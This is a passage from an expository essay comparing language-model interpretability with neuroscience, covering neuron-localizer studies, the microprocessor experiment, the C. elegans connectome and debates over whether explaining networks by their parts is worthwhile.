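The evidence that the units respond only to grammar is weaker. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, only a little less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. When the team ablated a rule's units, they tested the model only on that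 rule, so it remains unclear whether the units shared by several kinds of agreement are the ones that matter.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Units | How the researchers chose them | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference in activation | Large effect for language, mixed for reasoning |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference in activation | No more harm than controls |
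| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference in activation | Slightly more harm than controls |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference in activation | More harm than random units, but very uneven |
| Wu and colleagues | MLP neurons | Estimated effect, then difference in activation | Depends on the ranking |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Estimated effect | Large effects, mostly within a domain |

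Layer outputs worked for language but not for reasoning. The type of unit was the same in both cases, so the difference more likely comes from the contrast between stimuli. Sentences differ from non-words in almost everything that a language model learns, while stories about false beliefs differ from stories about outdated photographs in one subtle respect. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small effect with many more stories, which suggests that the earlier localizers also used too few.

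Layer outputs are nevertheless poorly suited to finding fine distinctions, because their axes are close to arbitrary. Setting one coordinate to zero is also less precise than ablating an MLP neuron, because it removes what every earlier layer contributed to that coordinate.

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that selection matters, because they changed the ranking while keeping the same kind of neuron. Replacement values probably matter less for Han and colleagues' findings, which were similar whether they set neurons to zero or to their averages. But Han and colleagues used different units, a different selection method and different tasks from Jamaa and colleagues, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Friston's factorial design would answer this by testing all 12 combinations of two kinds of unit, two selection methods and three replacement values on the same models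 and tasks.

The word "language" also means different things in these studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, because it no longer understands the prompt. Yet removing the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified lowered scores on other tasks by less than half a point. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a contrast that includes everything that separates meaningful text from gibberish, whereas Han and colleagues used pairs that differ in details such as singular and plural, which a model can get wrong and still add 86 and 15. Both findings can be correct, but "language neuron" would be a misleading label for the neurons Han and colleagues found, and "grammar and word-form neuron" would be closer.

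Labels from functional localizers describe a group of neurons rather than each neuron in it. A list of 2,000 neurons that matter for arithmetic might include some that respond to digits, some that help with carrying and some that help produce the answer. Labelling each of them "arithmetic" would repeat the mistake of giving every cell in a voxel the name of its brain area.

### Whether brains and models support each other

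Han and colleagues argue that if brains and language models divide their work in the same way, the division may be a general feature of intelligent systems, much as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains they had taken from neuroscience. The brain might separate functions to save energy, since fewer neurons then need to be active at once. The models' training doesn't penalize active neurons, so saving energy can't be the only possible cause. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that separation stops different computations, and the learning of different skills, from interfering with one another.

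The result does show that specialization can develop without biological limits on energy use. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because brains and models did not develop specialization as independently as birds and bats evolved wings. People wrote the models' training text, and they write about feelings, falling objects and arithmetic in different ways. The researchers also chose tasks to fit divisions that neuroscientists had already drawn, and many of those tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. Tasks about cooking, law, music and football might separate into four groups just as neatly, even though neuroscientists have not proposed a brain network for each of these topics.

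Finding specialized units in a language model can't strongly support the existence of a matching brain network, because failing to find them hardly counts against it. When Jamaa and colleagues failed to find separate units for theory of mind in models, nobody took this as evidence against a theory-of-mind network in the brain, since the evidence for that network comes from scans and patients. The fusiform face area would likewise be no less real if language models had no specialized neurons, and its existence does not make any neuron label more likely to be correct.

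The face area is also a patch of tissue with a definite location. In the models, neurons for the three kinds of reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, where their positions relative to one another have no meaning. The overlap results therefore support specialization in language models, but not the idea that neurons with the same function are grouped in one place. A researcher who wants to find the social reasoning neurons in a new model has to run the localizer again rather than start from a map of an old one.

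## The microprocessor experiment and the limits of full access

Han and colleagues found neurons that matter for social reasoning in language models, while Jamaa and colleagues found no such units. We have no independent account of how those models work that would show which result is right. One way to check a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip. The methods produced many results but didn't reveal how the chip works.

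### A chip as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the chip's computations. The team inferred another 1,018 from the circuit's layout, then built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

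Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on like a neuron's electrical impulse, and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) like three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the first ten seconds of each game as it started up.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. A chain of one-bit adders adds them. Given 1 and 1, a one-bit adder outputs 0 and carries 1 to the next adder. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged every method by how close it came to this kind of explanation.

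### Transistors for Donkey Kong

They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---:|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". Each one helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that any game can use. Suppose damaging one of them makes addition go wrong only when the sum is 128 or more. A game that adds 20 and 30 as it starts up will run normally, while one that adds 100 and 60 may crash.

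The number of apparently specific transistors also depends on how many games the researcher tries. A transistor that both Donkey Kong and Pitfall need will look specific to Donkey Kong if the study leaves out Pitfall. If Jonas and Kording had used only two of their three games, about 257 transistors, on average, would have seemed specific to one game. A fourth game would probably have shown that some of the 186 were not specific either, though it might also have added new ones.

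### Tuning curves, correlations and components

They then looked for each transistor's preferred stimulus by measuring how often it switched on for each brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some responded most at a single brightness, like a cell in the visual cortex that prefers one angle. Yet none of the five they plotted is directly connected with brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip does different work at different stages of a game, and the picture also changes between stages.

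Jonas and Kording measured correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent was very bad at predicting how many would switch on together. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the chip it came from very simple interactions.

The researchers averaged the activity of all the transistors in each region, much as a voxel pools the activity of neurons. The averages showed rhythms that resembled brain waves and differed between regions, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers also used *Granger causality*, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. This method correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip collects results,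 but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Only the last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated the recordings as

X ≈ WH

X lists the activity of every transistor at every moment, H contains six patterns of activity over time, and W records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Jonas and Kording chose the number of patterns by hand, settling on six because it gave the most readable result, then compared the patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. Some patterns closely matched the clock signal that synchronizes the chip, and another matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These findings are correct, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

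The analyses failed partly because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a recording never isolates one of them. The researchers also did not look for a hierarchy in which transistors form gates and gates form adders. More data would not have helped, because they already had complete recordings.

### A designed chip and a trained network

Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalizing from the chip to the brain, because a small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas evolution and learning shaped the brain. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is far more complicated.

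Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so there was no reason to expect a Donkey Kong transistor. A Colorado neuron is more plausible, because a language model has no separate store of facts, and any information about Colorado that isn't in its prompt comes from its weights. The experiment still shows that such a label isn't established just because a unit responds strongly or because removing it impairs only one task.

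Better stimuli might also have helped. If the chip had only added numbers, damage to the adders would have stood out. Jonas and Kording avoided such programs because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform one isolated computation. Researchers can come much closer to isolating a computation in a language model, as Arora and colleagues did with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb should be "is" or "are".

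A good hypothesis would have helped even more, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Nobody has a list of such parts for a brain or a language model. Jonas and Kording think that guessing and testing hypotheses will eventually succeed if the brain is simple, but may never succeed if it isn't.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Like brains, they process information in parallel through weighted connections and acquire their abilities by learning. She also sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows how they work. Researchers who know the answer in advance may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided the analysis. Without a known answer, they have to judge a method by whether it leads to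 a hypothesis that later experiments confirm.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The usual form of the microscopic roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the hermaphrodite, has only 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published its wiring diagram, the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Almost 40 years later, Emmons (2024) reported in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that researchers had still only partly described the circuits behind its behaviour. The function of 26 of the 46 classes of interneurons, which mostly pass signals between other neurons, was largely unknown.

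The worm's wiring diagram is far from complete data, though people often cite the worm as proof that complete data doesn't bring understanding. The diagram often doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured what the diagram leaves out by activating neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms and recording how the other neurons responded. They found a reliable effect in 1,310 of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they tested, which were about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

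A simulation based on the wiring predicted the sizes of these responses less accurately than predicting the average response every time would have (R² below 0). Predictions remained poor even when Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements. Part of the reason is that the worm's neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. A language model has no hidden signals of this kind, because its weights and the rules for combining them determine everything it computes.

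The worm is also better understood than the argument implies. Experimenters have explained parts of particular behaviours by controlling neurons with light, although *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that the wiring alone can't predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists neurons that control the rhythm of the worm's movement. It also lists single neurons that both hold a memory used in following chemicals and regulate several behaviours, so one neuron can have more than one identifiable role.

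### What full access to a network includes

A researcher with a model's weights and its training records has several advantages that neuroscientists lack:

| What the researcher can do | The difficulty in a brain |
|---|---|
| Record every activation | Electrodes reach few cells, and each voxel in a scan pools many |
| Read every weight | Wiring diagrams often omit the strength and sign of connections |
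| Repeat a run exactly | A cell's response varies from one trial to the next |
| Try any input | Sessions are short, and subjects tire or leave |
| Make any edit and undo it | Damage and drugs affect other tissue, and the brain adapts |
| Make unlimited copies | Every brain is different, and laboratories can't share one |
| Return to saved stages of training | Nobody can restore a brain to an earlier state |

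Chris Olah listed many of these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on why his job seemed so much easier than a neuroscientist's, and urged researchers to exploit them as ruthlessly as possible. One easily overlooked advantage is that everyone can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about the Jennifer Aniston cell can't test that cell. Olah's collaborators all knew one neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and he could recognize other neurons by eye in an image that a colleague elsewhere had posted online.

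Two of the advantages in the note apply less well to language models. InceptionV1 uses the same detectors at every position in an image, so its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million cells in the human primary visual cortex. People could examine them all by hand. A transformer also reuses its neurons for every token, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still has 458,752 distinct ones. Olah also valued generated images, where anything that appears is there because it made the neuron fire more. Text is harder to adjust in small steps. Even for image models, such images had misled researchers about the cat-and-car neuron.

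Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point to two further advantages. Researchers can know every stimulus a network has received, and they can calculate gradients. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so researchers cannot use it directly on a brain.

Few people have all this access. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the replies. An outside researcher has less access to those models than a neuroscientist with a single electrode has to a brain. Even open models often come without their training data or the checkpoints saved during training, although Pythia and OLMo come with both.

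### What full access leaves open

Complete recordings don't determine which parts to label. Emmons used an algorithm to divide the worm's wiring into ten communities, but warns that the boundaries depend on the algorithm and on an arbitrary setting. Similarly, according to research that Hu and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features, although groups of features cover much the same part of the activation space. A label for one of those features may therefore describe a single training run of the autoencoder better than it describes the model.

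Access to a network also doesn't settle what a concept means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, from its *content*, which is what it represents. Suppose a neuron labelled "deception" fires on 100 passages, of which 60 contain lies and 40 leave out something the user would want to know. If leaving something out counts as deception, every firing is correct, but if it doesn't, 40 percent are false alarms. Researchers can't decide between these definitions by taking more recordings of the network, however precise.

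Researchers who can run a model on any input still need to know which inputs to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so any test covers a tiny fraction of them. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that real users phrase questions in more varied ways than experimenters do. They recommend testing explanations on users' questions too, but nobody knows what those will be for a model that isn't yet in use.

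Finally, full access isn't enough to decide between explanations that fit equally well. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that measuring how similarly two systems respond is of limited use for identifying their architecture. As with the "chess" neuron, someone has to think of a rival explanation before an experiment can rule it out. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

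### Which field should learn from the other

Barrett and colleagues think neuroscience and network research can borrow from each other. They conclude that better tools for recording brains are necessary but not sufficient, because researchers had full access to artificial networks and still didn't understand them. They also want better data analysis and theories that explain the results. They caution that methods that are informative about networks may not suit brains, because the two differ in the details of how they work.

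Lindsay is less worried about those differences. She argues that a method needs only data that satisfy its assumptions, just as neuroscientists can apply the same analysis to two species whose brains work differently. When a brain study leaves something unexplained, researchers can blame an area they didn't record, but they can't do that with a network because they have full access to it. In 2023, Lindsay and David Bau again proposed using networks to test neuroscience's tools, according to the abstract quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. Lindsay has also suggested merging the fields and thinks neuroscience would gain the most, according to The Transmitter.

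Vilas and colleagues instead want interpretability researchers to learn from neuroscience's mistakes. They object that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without saying what the component does. They follow David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's 1976 framework in asking for an account at several levels: the problem the system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, the basic operations in those steps, and the components that carry them out.

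Their example is a model completing "The capital of France is". In a simplified version of one proposed method, the model raises the scores of words associated with France, separately raises those of words associated with capitals, adds the two and picks the highest. With invented numbers:

| Word | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| wine | 3 | 0 | 3 |
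| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This is more informative than the label "France neurons" because it predicts the effect of removing the scores from "France". Paris and Rome will then tie at 2, so the model should still name a capital but may name the wrong one. Arora and colleagues saw a very similar effect in Llama. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

Hu and colleagues turn the same concern into a series of checks, which the chip illustrates. They warn that every result depends on how the researcher measured it, and forcing transistors off instead of on might have given different counts. The choice of unit is a hypothesis, and registers or adders may explain the chip better than transistors do. They also distinguish between information that is represented and information that is used. Some transistors are tuned to brightness, but this doesn't show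 that the chip uses them to set the brightness. A "Donkey Kong transistor" is causally relevant to the game, but its causal role is to help add numbers. Even a correct list of roles doesn't show how the parts work together, and an explanation should be tested on other tasks and systems to see which parts of it still hold.

These researchers agree that finding a component is only a first step, but they disagree about where research should start. Vilas and colleagues describe Olah's approach as studying a network's smallest parts without a theory in advance, then working upwards. They argue that nobody can do this without assumptions, because researchers already make some when they choose which parts, inputs and behaviours to study. They compare the approach to the large projects to map the human brain's connections, which critics say promised far more than they delivered. They recommend working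 from both directions, using a theory of the task to guide the search for components and the components found to rule out some theories.

Researchers also disagree about how to test the methods. Jonas and Kording, like Vilas and colleagues, recommend trying them on systems whose design is known, while Lindsay fears that this favours methods that find only the kind of answer people expect. A method that can't find an adder in a chip has a clear weakness, but one that can may still miss an algorithm that no engineer would have designed, so tests on other kinds of system are useful too.

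They also differ on whether there is a right level of description. Hu and colleagues want researchers to look for the level at which an explanation stays the same across tasks and models. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and think the best description depends on whether the goal is to control a model, predict its behaviour or detect deception. On their view, neurons could be the best units for explaining how a model handles a verb but poor units for explaining how it lies.

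### Whether understanding by parts is the wrong goal

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject much of this programme. They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think researchers should likewise start with patterns across the whole network.

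Their main argument is that compressing a large model into an explanation a person can hold in mind has to leave things out. The model's weights can take up terabytes, while such an explanation might fill less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a description that short captured everything the model does, nobody would need such a large model. The explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

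They also point to a poor record. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. According to one version of the essay, Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority. The publisher's own version, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), makes the much narrower claim that this applied only to its researchers' work on sparse autoencoders.

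Williams and colleagues reply that explaining a mechanism doesn't mean reducing everything to its smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. A pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism too. This answers the charge of reductionism, but it doesn't show that labelling single neurons is worthwhile. Lindsay claims, more modestly, that some description of a trained network should be shorter than a list of all its weights and activations, even if no simple one exists.

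The compression argument is a convincing objection to short explanations of an entire model, but a much weaker one to short explanations of a single behaviour, such as Llama's choice between "is" and "are", which it makes with a circuit of about 100 neurons. The 2026 results also make it hard to claim that this research has produced almost nothing, although detectors built from labelled neurons still usually performed worse than trained classifiers.

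The point about rare cases is harder to answer, but it applies equally to *representation engineering*, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. This method identifies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They report that it can make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But researchers find a pattern for honesty from a set of examples, and that pattern can fail on an unusual prompt just as a neuron's label can.
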